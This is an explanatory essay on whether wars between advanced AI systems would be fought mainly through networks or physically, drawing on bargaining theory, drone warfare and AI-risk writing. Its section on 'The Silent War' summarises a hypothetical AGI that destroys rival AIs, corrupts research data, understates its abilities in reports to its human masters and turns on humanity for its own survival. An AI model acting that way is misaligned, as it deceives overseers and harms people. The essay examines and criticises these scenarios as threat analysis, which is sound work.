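# Would conflict between advanced AI systems be mainly cyber or physical, and what part would humans play?

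## What is the question, and what counts as cyber or physical conflict?

Conflict between advanced AI systems means fighting in which the parties, or the forces they use, are AI systems that can plan and carry out long, varied tasks at least as well as skilled people. Such a conflict is still hypothetical, but militaries already use narrower AI to find and strike targets, and writers on military affairs and on AI risk have begun to argue about how more capable systems would fight.

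One claim is that advanced AI systems would fight mainly through computer networks. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, made this claim most fully in a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work. In the essay, one AGI destroys another in a single hidden strike, and the people nearby notice only that a system has stopped working. The other claim is that machine forces could fight without people. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2023) describes people moving from approving what military machines do, to watching them, to trailing behind them, and suggests that battlefields may eventually become untenable for humans. He presents this as a thought piece about the next century, "perhaps less", and expects AGI to be decades away.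 *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the same press, predicts AGI within a decade or sooner.

Either claim could be true without the other. Two AI systems might fight entirely through networks while human crews run the power stations that supply both, or they might fight with robot armies and no humans near the front.

### Who fights whom

Writers disagree partly because they have different wars in mind. States or firms may use AI systems as weapons or tools against each other. AI systems may fight each other for goals of their own, which no government or company gave them. Or AI systems may fight people.

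A. Nobody's essay covers all of these in one argument. A nation or company builds a "hunter-killer" AGI to remove rival AGIs, the system then eliminates competitors to ensure its own survival, and finally it turns on humanity because people could always build another competitor. The balance between cyber and physical means changes along the way. The essay argues that destroying a rival AGI would take network attacks and perhaps strikes on a few key sites, while destroying humanity would take millions of killing machines, simultaneous strikes on every continent and a long watch for survivors. Readers who agree on all this may still expect different kinds of war, a loud physical one if they picture AI fighting people or a quiet one if they picture AI fighting AI.

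AI systems that serve a state are harder to distinguish from AI systems that serve themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate, which includes extortion and everyday social dilemmas as well as war. It also notes that AI agents can each be faithful to their own side and still come into conflict if the sides' interests diverge. From outside, a battle between two obedient systems might look much like one between two disobedient systems. The two cases differ in who can call off the fighting and what each side is trying to protect. A government has territory and citizens to protect, while a system with its own goals might try to protect little except the machines it runs on.

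Whether conflict between AI systems would be cyber or physical is mainly a question about these two cases. War against people is marginally relevant, because the same systems may depend on human labour or fear human interference.

Nearly all the direct evidence concerns states. Russia and Ukraine use AI-assisted drones against each other every day, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that in the war in Iran, AI automated or advised on steps that come before and after a weapon is aimed and fired. No war has yet involved AI systems with goals of their own, so the evidence about them comes from theory, simulations and the behavior of present-day agents. The war in Ukraine can still help us understand the physical limits on such systems, such as range, fuel and radio links, because these apply to a machine whoever it serves,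 but it is much less informative about their motives.

### Cyber operations, physical force and the overlap

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt, corrupt or seize another party's systems. One example is an intruder copying files from a rival laboratory's servers.

Physical force, which soldiers call kinetic force, is the use of weapons or machines to destroy, seize or hold people, objects or places. In Operation Spiderweb, for example, Ukraine sent small quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. The attack counts as physical rather than cyber because explosives caused the harm, even though the drones carried a lot of software.

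A cyber-physical attack is a cyber operation that causes physical damage. For example, an intruder might use a network to take over the controller of a power-station turbine and run the turbine past its safe speed until it breaks.

A. Nobody uses "cyber-physical attack" more loosely, to mean a network attack that may be accompanied by strikes on data centres, power sources and offline backups. Under the definitions above, the combination is both a cyber operation and an act of physical force. One item in the essay's list, hacked industrial robots that attack nearby machines, does fit the strict sense. The distinction matters for the claim under test because a war that involves drones over data centres is no longer confined to the network, however it began.

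Some hostile acts fall outside both categories. Someone who jams a drone's radio link doesn't break into a network or fire a weapon, but most drones that lose their link crash or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Jamming is non-kinetic, but soldiers class it as electronic warfare, so "non-kinetic" is a poor synonym for "cyber". The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, covers both kinetic and non-kinetic force but excludes cyberspace capabilities.

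### Weights and compute

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Hammond and colleagues call easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI, one that lets a developer spread the huge cost of one training run over millions of running copies.

A file of weights does nothing while it sits on a disk. To get an answer or an action out of the model, a computer has to load the weights into its chips' memory and do arithmetic with them for every word or step. The chips, and the data centres that house them, are the system's compute. A realistic model might have a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which would take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. But the fast memory of a leading AI chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so one running copy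 would need several such chips, plus power and cooling for them. A system that does the work of thousands of people would need a great many running copies.

An attacker's choice of means depends on which of these things the attacker is after. Stealing the weights gives the attacker the model but leaves the owner's copy intact. Erasing a model is much harder, since the attacker has to reach every copy, including any on "air-gapped" machines, which have no network connection. A. Nobody concedes this difficulty, which brings physical strikes into an argument otherwise about networks. If the attacker only wants to stop a model from running, cutting off its chips or electricity may be enough, and either an intrusion or a bomb can do that. Chips can't be copied as weights can, so a side that loses its compute has to build, buy or seize more.

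### Uncrewed, autonomous, and the person in the loop

An uncrewed vehicle has no person on board, but many uncrewed vehicles are not autonomous. An autonomous vehicle chooses and carries out actions, such as selecting a target, without a person deciding at that step.

The drones over Ukraine are the clearest case. According to CSIS's paper, drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to a human operator. One hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, takes three to six people: the pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to decide on the strike. Similarly, a report that robots alone assaulted a Russian position shows that no soldiers went in with them, but not who was steering them.

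Even careful outlets blur the distinction between autonomous systems and drones flown by people. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report on the Autonomous Warfare Command that the US defence secretary announced on 30 September 2026, says "AI-driven autonomous systems" have proved decisive in recent conflicts. It also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties, but if CSIS's description is right, people were flying most of those drones.

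Military writers describe the human part in a decision to use force in terms of a loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the usual definitions. With a person in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that person has selected. A person on the loop can monitor the weapon and halt it. With the person out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. Under stricter definitions that fit any AI system, a person in the loop must approve each use of force, a person on the loop can only watch and stop it, and a person out of the loop does none of these.

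The stricter wording matters because the Pentagon's version lets an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones start to hunt for them one by one. Nobody approved each strike, and it is unclear under the directive whether a person chose those targets.

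Where a weapon falls in this scheme also depends as much on its orders as on its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as a system with an operator on the loop, able to complete a mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The Israeli Harpy could find and attack enemy radars unaided in the early 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's test. Accounts of American policy also conflict. A Defense Department spokesperson told NOTUS in June 2026 (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", but *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists the idea that the policy requires this among its myths about the policy.

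The sources also differ on whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone, partly because they define autonomy differently. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that reportedly selects and strikes targets without an operator. CSIS's paper states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with this same drone, but a few pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The Pentagon's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets. CSIS's requires a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and chooses how to hit it. The V2U could meet the Pentagon's definition without meeting CSIS's, but the public evidence rests heavily on Ukrainian intelligence about an enemy weapon, so even that is uncertain.

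The "loop" in these terms covers only the decision to strike, so none of them describes a machine force that could fight without people. People built the Harpy, fuelled it, carried it to the launcher and chose the day to launch it. A force without people would also have to steer, supply, repair and command itself.

### What "predominantly cyber" could mean

A conflict might count as mainly cyber if most of its incidents are cyber operations, if cyber operations do most of the damage, or if a cyber operation decides the outcome. A war can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

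Russia's air campaign shows how much a weapon's share of attacks can differ from its share of the destruction, though both weapons in this example are physical. In October 2025, according to CSIS, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities. Drones made up 96 per cent of the total, but a large missile carries several times the explosive of a Shahed, so missiles probably caused well over 4 per cent of the destruction. We can't tell from these figures which strikes, if any, changed the course of the war.

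In an invented example, two firms' AI systems fight for a month. They break into each other's networks 2,000 times, mostly to spy. Drones hit one data centre on three nights and do more financial damage than all the intrusions combined. The contest ends when an intruder finds and wipes the loser's last copy of its weights. This war is mainly cyber if judged by the number of incidents or by the deciding blow, but mainly physical if judged by damage. If it ended instead with an intruder switching off the alarms and a drone then cutting the last power line, the deciding blow would be physical, although it might have failed without the intrusion.

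Each measure has a weakness of its own:

| Measure | What it asks | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Which kind of action was more frequent? | Intrusions are cheap and missiles are not, so if every attempt at spying counts, almost any modern conflict comes out as cyber |
| Damage | Which kind of action destroyed more? | Lives, money, chips and weights have no common unit; deleting weights breaks no object and may still cost an owner everything spent on training |
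| Deciding blow | Without which action would the loser have held out? | Several actions may pass the test at once, and the answer depends on a war that did not happen |

All three measures classify actions by their means, so a cyber-physical attack that wrecks a turbine through a network counts as cyber, even though the damage is physical. This rule slightly favours the claim that AI systems would fight through networks. If a conflict counted as cyber only because of such attacks, it would be weak support for the view that the hardware would survive.

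No one's prediction is about the deciding blow, meaning a single strike from which the rival never recovers. A count of incidents could not confirm or refute a claim about that strike, even if it showed far more cyber incidents than physical ones, or the reverse.

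## Why would AI systems fight when fighting destroys what they want?

Suppose two AI systems both want the same data centres. If they fight over them with missiles, the winner gets only whatever survives, and both would have done better to agree beforehand on the split that the war was likely to produce. Human wars raise the same puzzle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses a simple model to analyse it for states, and several writers have since applied Fearon's reasoning to AI.

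### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they go to war, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B wins it. Whoever wins, the war reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, measured on the same scale as the prize. A's expected payoff from fighting is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers a deal to war if it gets more than p − cA. B prefers a deal if it gets more than 1 − p − cB, which means A gets less than p + cB. So any split that gives A between p − cA and p + cB is better than war for both sides. This bargaining range has width cA + cB. A weaker side gets a worse deal, but a deal that both prefer to war exists as long as fighting destroys something they value.

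Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the sides can usually add payments, link the dispute to another one or draw lots. Mafia families apparently drew lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a problem of trust, since the loser of a lottery can still refuse to hand over the prize.

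The model measures the losses from fighting relative to what a side hopes to gain. A system that expects to be deleted if it loses a dispute might regard losing half its data centres as a small loss. The losses from physical war could also be small in this sense if the stakes were high enough.

### Cheaper fighting can leave no room for a deal

So far both sides have agreed on p. Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at 0.65, while B puts A's chance at 0.55. A works out the least it will accept from its own estimate, and B works out the most it will concede from a different one. These invented figures show what happens if physical war would cost each side 0.2 and cyber conflict would cost each side 0.02:

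| | Physical war | Cyber conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Least A will accept | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.65 − 0.02 = 0.63 |
| Most B will concede to A | 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75 | 0.55 + 0.02 = 0.57 |
| Room for a deal | 0.30 | None; the sides are 0.06 apart |

A deal exists only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be larger than the gap between their estimates, which here is 0.10. Those losses would be 0.40 in a physical war but only 0.04 in a cyber conflict, so no deal exists in the cyber case.

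People often expect AI systems to fight through networks because physical war is wasteful. In this model, that waste also gives them a reason not to fight at all. An attacker that can seize a data centre without damaging it has less reason to settle, so less destructive weapons may lead to more fighting. But such weapons aren't enough by themselves to cause a war. If both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.6, and fighting would lose each side 0.02 of the value at stake, they can still agree to give A any share between 0.58 and 0.62.

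### Cheap attacks that settle little

Fearon assumes that the winner of a war gets its favourite outcome. A cyber attack might not achieve that, since stealing some files or shutting down a data centre for a week leaves most of the dispute unresolved. If winning the cyber conflict in the table decided only a tenth of the prize, the disagreement about the odds would be worth only 0.01, while the joint cost would still be 0.04, so a deal would be possible again. With these figures, the attack has to decide at least 40 per cent of the prize before there is no room for a deal.

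Fearon notes that weapons can widen the range of settlements both sides prefer to war if they make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. This is because a side that cares most about survival fears such a war. If each of two AI systems could destroy the other's last copy, both might be more willing to settle, at least if neither gained much by striking first.

Cyber conflict may also escalate. If it turned physical, each side would lose 0.2 on top of the 0.02. If both sides put the chance of escalation above 15 per cent, their combined expected loss would exceed the 0.10 gap, and they would bargain. Below that, they fight, and if they have misjudged the chance, they may end up in the destructive physical war they would have bargained to avoid.

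The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a blog essay about rival states that each control an obedient AGI, makes a similar point without the arithmetic. A war between such states could start in cyberspace, so people may believe it will stay there and kill few humans, which makes starting one seem less harmful. The essay still concludes that obedient AGI would not greatly raise the probability of conflict. If one state pulls far ahead, the other can do little to resist, and if they stay level, AI may help defenders more than attackers. But the essay also describes a war of attrition in which each side does constant damage just below the threshold of detection. That conflict would be mainly cyber if measured by the number of incidents, and it might never produce a decisive attack.

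Fearon's model can show what makes fighting more likely, but it does not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one dispute turned violent and a similar one did not is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Why capable systems might miss a deal

The gap between 0.65 and 0.55 needs explaining, because two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate under the standard definition of rationality that Fearon uses. If their estimates differ, each side must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it.

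In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's account to AI systems. He argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents end up in a conflict that leaves them all worse off than they could have been for one of three reasons: private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination. He also describes preferences that make all three problems worse.

Private information causes wars when a side has reasons to hide or distort it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its war plan to prove its strength, it would have helped Russia defeat Japan. This problem is acute for cyber weapons, because the most convincing way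 for a system to prove it can break into a rival's network is to point to the flaw it would use, which the rival can then repair.

Even if AI systems disclosed everything they knew, their estimates might still differ. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that systems trained separately may start with different assumptions about how other agents behave, perhaps only because their training began with different random numbers. One system could then take a threat seriously while its rival treats it as a bluff. Fearon's argument that shared information leads to shared estimates depends on both sides starting with the same assumptions, and two such systems might not.

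A commitment problem arises when both sides can see a deal they prefer to war but at least one would have a reason to break it. One such reason is the advantage of striking first. A peaceful deal can hold only if attacking first rather than second improves a side's odds of winning by less than cA + cB, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. To rule out peace, the improvement would have to exceed 40 percentage points if each side would lose 0.2 in a physical war, but only 4 points if each would lose 0.02 in a cyber conflict. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a first-strike advantage that large, and thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would keep.

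Even agents that can keep their promises may fight if they commit to incompatible demands. Suppose that A commits to accepting no less than 0.6 of the prize and B, unaware of this, commits to accepting no less than 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, and the more reliably each side keeps its commitment, the more likely they are to fight. Systems may also disagree about what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk presents evidence from people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, but across 15 small-scale societies the averages ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that agents shaped by different environments can bring incompatible ideas of fairness to the same bargain.

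Clifton worries about preferences such as spite, a taste for risk, and an unforgiving willingness to punish a rival forever rather than settle for less. In Fearon's terms, a spiteful system offsets its own losses with some of its rival's, which narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. Clifton thinks it unlikely that any system would be spiteful enough to offset its losses entirely. Milder spite is easier to imagine, because training that rewards agents for beating their opponents, rather than for doing well, gives them a reason to accept a loss if the opponent loses more.

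### Inspection, joint successors and mergers

AI systems might have ways to avoid war that states lack. Two systems could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the originals need to reach a bargain, so that each side learns the other's strength but not its secrets. They could then hold a lottery instead of fighting, with each side's odds equal to its odds of winning the war.

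They could also commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. Neither side would have to trust the other's promises, because the successor would then hold the power.

Clifton gives two reasons why AI systems might fail to avoid conflict early on by building more transparent successors. Such successors may take time and effort to design, so a system that works on becoming trustworthy may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AI systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's inner workings. Until then, they might be little better than humans at solving these problems. He also suspects that very complex systems, perhaps whole civilisations of AGIs in the far future, could never fully disclose how willing they are to fight, because the only way to find out might be to run simulations of them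 that take a lot of resources.

Inspection is also difficult because letting a rival examine a model freely means handing over a copy of the weights, which the owner wants to protect. The two sides would have to examine the copies on hardware that neither controlled, and each would need some assurance that the copy it examined was the model the other was running.

Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton warns that a system whose threats are more credible may make more threats and carry out more of them. Hammond and colleagues list both limiting agents' power to commit and increasing transparency between agents as research directions. That seems right, since it isn't clear that more power to commit leads to more peace.

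The companies or governments that build the systems could also act earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk says they could coordinate on training so that their separate systems bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together, leaving no second system to fight. It argues that developers could reach agreement more easily than their systems could, because developers know less about who would gain from each arrangement and so have less to haggle over. A close race makes such an agreement less certain, because each developer settles its design before seeing what the other has chosen.

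In a merger, the developers also have to divide something, such as shares in the joint system or influence over its goals. They therefore have their own bargaining problem, but they face it before either has a system capable of fighting a war.

### From war with people to war between AI systems

*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the bargaining model to conflict between AGI and humanity, and argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between them. Goldstein considers systems with roughly human levels of power, because a far stronger side would have little reason to bargain. He does not discuss war between AI systems, and some of the causes he identifies apply to that case better than others.

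Goldstein's case for information failures applies partly to conflict between AI systems. He observes that nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of winning a war, and that AI systems' inner workings are obscure. He adds that the fighting may be mostly digital, over access to information or control of large parts of the internet, with little track record to learn from. These problems would also make it harder for one AI system to judge another. His other reasons depend on the differences between people and machines. Two AI systems would both think quickly, and neither would make the human mistake of assuming that an AI can only be a docile tool. If they were built alike, they might also analyse evidence alike.

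The explanation of war by shifts in power also carries over, but less simply. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep gaining on humanity through larger training runs, sudden jumps in ability and AI-assisted improvement of AI, so humanity can't trust them to keep to today's bargain. Fearon gives a precise condition for this kind of war, using a model in which two sides divide a prize in every period and value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from p1 to p2 and stay there, B does better to attack now whenever δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², where cB is B's losses from fighting.

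Suppose A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now (p1), and both sides value each period's prize at 0.9 times the one before (δ). If war would do B damage worth a fifth of the total value of all present and future prizes, B attacks when it expects A's later chance of winning (p2) to exceed about 0.58. If the damage would be only a fiftieth, the threshold is about 0.56. The damage hardly changes the threshold because a stronger A will later push B down to what B could get by fighting then, so B avoids little of the loss by waiting. Cheap cyber weapons therefore do little to encourage this kind of preventive war, which depends mainly on how far the balance of power is about to shift. They do much more to encourage wars that start because a side misjudges its odds.

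Two AI systems could both grow quickly without either gaining on the other. The danger would come from a new training run or data centre that put one of them ahead. Goldstein considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous shifts, because rivals can't adjust their bargain step by step. The Metasophist is less worried, arguing that when systems compete on quality rather than quantity, the next breakthrough may change the ranking. Fearon's condition assumes that a lead lasts, and a system that expects to catch up soon has less reason to attack.

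Compute makes this worse because it is both something to fight over and a source of power. Goldstein notes that a bargain over an AI's right to improve itself, or over an off-switch, would shift power between AI and people. Similarly, a system that conceded a data centre to a rival would face a stronger rival at the next negotiation, so it would have a reason to refuse an otherwise fair split.

Goldstein's last cause is the lack of focal points, which are conspicuous limits, such as a coastline or the ban on gas, that help enemies keep a war small. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Goldstein doubts that people and AI systems could find such limits, because an AI may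 have no cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs.

This cause applies least well to AI systems. Two AI systems would each have weights, chips and power supplies to protect, so they could agree to the same limits, such as spying on each other's data centres but never damaging them. Such an agreement would hold only while each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it. The Metasophist expects advanced AI intrusions to be so hard to detect that non-aggression pacts would be difficult to enforce. An intruder can also prepare to wreck a data centre while appearing only to spy on it.

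## Why do some writers expect AI systems to fight through computers?

An AI system is software, and it usually runs on machines that other machines can reach. An attacker that wants to stop a rival government eventually has to deal with people, buildings and land, but it might stop a rival AI system just by overwriting some files.

Network attacks are also fast. In 2003 the worm SQL Slammer, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, took out 75,000 systems in under ten minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Such attacks are easy to repeat, too. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers to be effective, because an attacker can run many of them at once, including against obscure systems that were never worth a human hacker's time.

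But automation also makes defence cheaper. In a recent contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found and patched software flaws at an average cost of about $152 each. That figure comes from the ACTION AI Institute, a research centre whose director advises one of the competing teams.

Another common argument in online discussions of AI risk is that physical war would destroy what AI systems run on. AI systems depend on power grids and the internet more than people do, and wars tend to damage both. People who make this argument often add that an AI's advantage is in thinking rather than combat, so it would be foolish for it to fight physically.

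Both points come from debates about AI fighting people. The first applies fairly well to two AI systems that share a grid, though a system with its own power station would have less to lose. The second applies less well, because if both systems think quickly, neither gains an advantage by fighting where quick thinking matters. Both might still get more out of their intelligence on a network, because a system can use a new idea for an intrusion within minutes, while a new drone design has to be manufactured first.

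### The Silent War

A. Nobody's essay, *The Silent War*, describes the attack in the most detail. The attacker first hides, so that the target doesn't know it has an enemy. It then maps the target's processors, the networks it depends on, its backups (including any on air-gapped servers) and its recovery procedures. It strikes only when it can reach all of these, and may wait if it can't confirm it has found them all. The strike could take seconds, since a longer fight would give the target time to respond.

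Researchers would then blame a technical fault and start again. The attacker might encourage this by corrupting research data to make the design look flawed, or by steering research away from new AGIs. If it had human masters, it would send them dull reports that understated how good it had become at destroying rivals.

To reach offline copies, the attacker might use drones, hijacked industrial robots, or people it has paid or manipulated into helping without knowing what they are doing. Witnesses would see the damage, which weakens the essay's claim that nobody would notice. They might not know who caused it, and might take a single warehouse fire for unrelated sabotage. But if several storage sites burned in the same minute that a leading AI system failed, investigators would probably connect the events.

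A. Nobody calls the idea speculative and lists evidence that would support it, such as AI projects that fail irreversibly without an apparent cause, or weights corrupted in a way that suggests intent. Unexplained surges in computing or electricity use might be another sign. But a perfectly hidden attack looks like an ordinary failure, so a string of ordinary failures would seem to confirm the theory. Corrupted weights would be better evidence, but the attacker in the essay tries to hide such traces.

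It's unclear whether A. Nobody still stands by the essay. A post on a second forum, apparently the same essay judging by the comments below it, now contains only the word "deleted". The word was also added to the web address of the Effective Altruism Forum page, but the full text stayed up without a retraction. In that later version, A. Nobody changed the introduction to say that the war would result from AGIs built specifically to hunt other AGIs. The original introduction had suggested that an AGI might attack rivals even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself. Under the new introduction, people could prevent the war by not building AGIs to hunt others, although according to the essay somebody inevitably would.

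### Destroying every copy

The plan fails if one usable copy survives. Suppose the target has n copies and the attacker destroys each with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is qⁿ. With q = 0.95 and n = 20, this is about 36 per cent, so the attacker will probably miss at least one copy.

| Chance of destroying each copy | All of 5 copies | All of 20 copies | All of 100 copies |
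|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

These figures favour the defender, because another copy of the weights costs little more than another drive. But they hold only if the copies fail independently, and often they don't. Copies of one model may run on the same operating system and be controlled by the same administrator accounts. If a single flaw gives access to all of them, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of exploiting it, the chance of destroying every copy is 95 per cent whether there are 20 or 2,000. SQL Slammer spread so widely because all those machines ran the same flawed database software.

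A few copies of a different kind can restore most of the protection. Suppose that 18 networked copies share a flaw that gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. The other two copies sit on drives in separate vaults, and the attacker has an even chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 20 is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24 per cent. The two drives protect the owner far more than the 18 networked copies do, and the attacker is also most likely to need a drone or a human accomplice to destroy them.

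However, weights stored on a drive can't run until someone loads them onto chips. An attacker that stopped every running copy might gain days or weeks while the owner restored the system. It could use that time to seize more compute, and so could win the war even if the backups survived.

A. Nobody partly accepts this, conceding that even a much stronger AGI might not be able to erase a rival completely. Instead, A. Nobody writes, the stronger AGI would suppress surviving copies and watch for new ones, growing stronger while the loser spent most of its effort on hiding. This seems more plausible than total destruction in seconds, but such a long campaign would give people many more chances to notice it.

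### Why complete knowledge is risky to get

The attacker also has to find the copies. To learn for certain where a rival keeps its backups and how it restores them, an attacker usually has to break into the rival's systems, and the rival may catch it. If the attacker needs 20 separate intrusions and each has a 3 per cent chance of discovery, the chance that the rival discovers at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. An attacker that guesses instead avoids this risk but can't be sure the strike will work.

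The essay suggests that the attacker could use predictive modelling to work out where hidden backups are likely to be. That might find many of them, but the attacker couldn't be sure it had found them all, because a drive in a safe sends no signals and its owner may have told nobody about it.

Waiting for certainty is also dangerous if the rival is preparing its own attack. The essay says both that a sensible AGI waits until success is certain and that AGIs would race to strike first, but an AGI in such a race may have to attack before it is certain. Suppose an AGI has a 36 per cent chance of a clean kill today and would have a 60 per cent chance in a year, but its rival has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it first. Waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, so it does better to attack now. If the chance of being struck first were 20 per cent, waiting would give it a 48 per cent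 chance, so it would do better to wait.

A weaker system has another reason to attack early, since even a failed strike might force a stronger rival to abandon its preparations and secure its own machines. Two well-matched AGIs that feared each other might therefore fight a hasty, messy war that could still be mainly cyber but probably wouldn't be silent.

### Does one hunter make war inevitable?

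In an essay, the writer A. Nobody argues that even if 99 per cent of AGIs preferred to cooperate, a single one that attacked without warning would force the rest to do the same. A. Nobody calls this basic game theory, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose that one AGI in 100 is an aggressor and the others can't tell which. An AGI that attacks another at random would hit the aggressor about one time in 100. The other 99 times, it would attack a system that would have left it alone, and give every other system a reason to treat it as the aggressor.

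The 99 could instead share warnings and agree to retaliate together against any attacker. The hunter would then have to defeat a coalition, or destroy all its members before any could warn the others. The essay's answer is that the hunter must be the most advanced AGI, since a weaker one couldn't reliably win. That explains what a hunter would need to succeed, but gives little reason to think whoever builds one will get that far ahead. If someone did, the others might not survive even if they cooperated.

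The essay compares the situation to nuclear weapons, which spread because one country's bomb gave others a reason to want their own. But this is an example of an arms race, and no nuclear-armed state has since used its weapons to eliminate a rival's. By the essay's logic, the United States should have attacked the Soviet Union in the 1950s, before the Soviet arsenal grew.

An AGI that successfully deleted a rival would lose almost nothing, whereas nuclear war would ruin even the winner. Fearon's model shows that smaller losses from fighting leave less room for a bargain. But an AGI whose attack failed would have revealed itself to a rival that still had backups and now had a strong reason to destroy it.

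### Programs that have fought each other

People have used programs to find and delete other programs since the early 1970s. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American firm BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper to follow Creeper and delete it. This was easy because the network was tiny and Creeper displayed a message revealing its presence on each machine it reached.

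Later worms competed for other people's machines. In 2003 Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Mirai, which infected cameras and routers in 2016, shut down competing malware and closed the connections that rivals might use to get in. Both removed the rival and kept the machine running, much as one would expect AI systems to do if they fought over compute. But they cleared rivals from individual machines, which is a much smaller task than finding every copy of a rival on any machine.

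In Core War, a game from 1984, short programs called warriors fight inside one simulated computer. Players write the warriors, and the simulator places them at random in a loop of memory, typically 8,000 cells that hold one instruction each. The warriors take turns executing instructions. One warrior can kill another by writing a fatal instruction where its opponent is about to execute. Some warriors scatter these instructions through the memory, some copy themselves, and some search for their opponent before they attack.

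In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the warriors. Its first attempts beat only 1.7 per cent of human-written warriors on average. The researchers then ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, in which the model repeatedly changed its programs and the search kept those that did best against that opponent. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 283 of the 294, but each beat or tied with only about 28 per cent on average.

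When Kumar and colleagues instead made each new warrior fight all the earlier winners, the programs became better against opponents they had not faced before. One of them beat about 80 per cent of the warriors written by humans. This suggests that a hunter designed for one rival might do badly against the next, but that practice against varied opponents helps. Some warriors formed circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If AGIs were like this, there might be no single hunter that could defeat all the others.

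The most successful warriors tended to split into many threads, meaning many points at which the program runs at once, because an opponent has to stop every thread to kill the warrior. Extra threads protect a warrior in the same way that backups protect a system. Attacking is otherwise easy in this game, because a warrior has only 8,000 cells to hide in, no offline copy and no owner to restore it.

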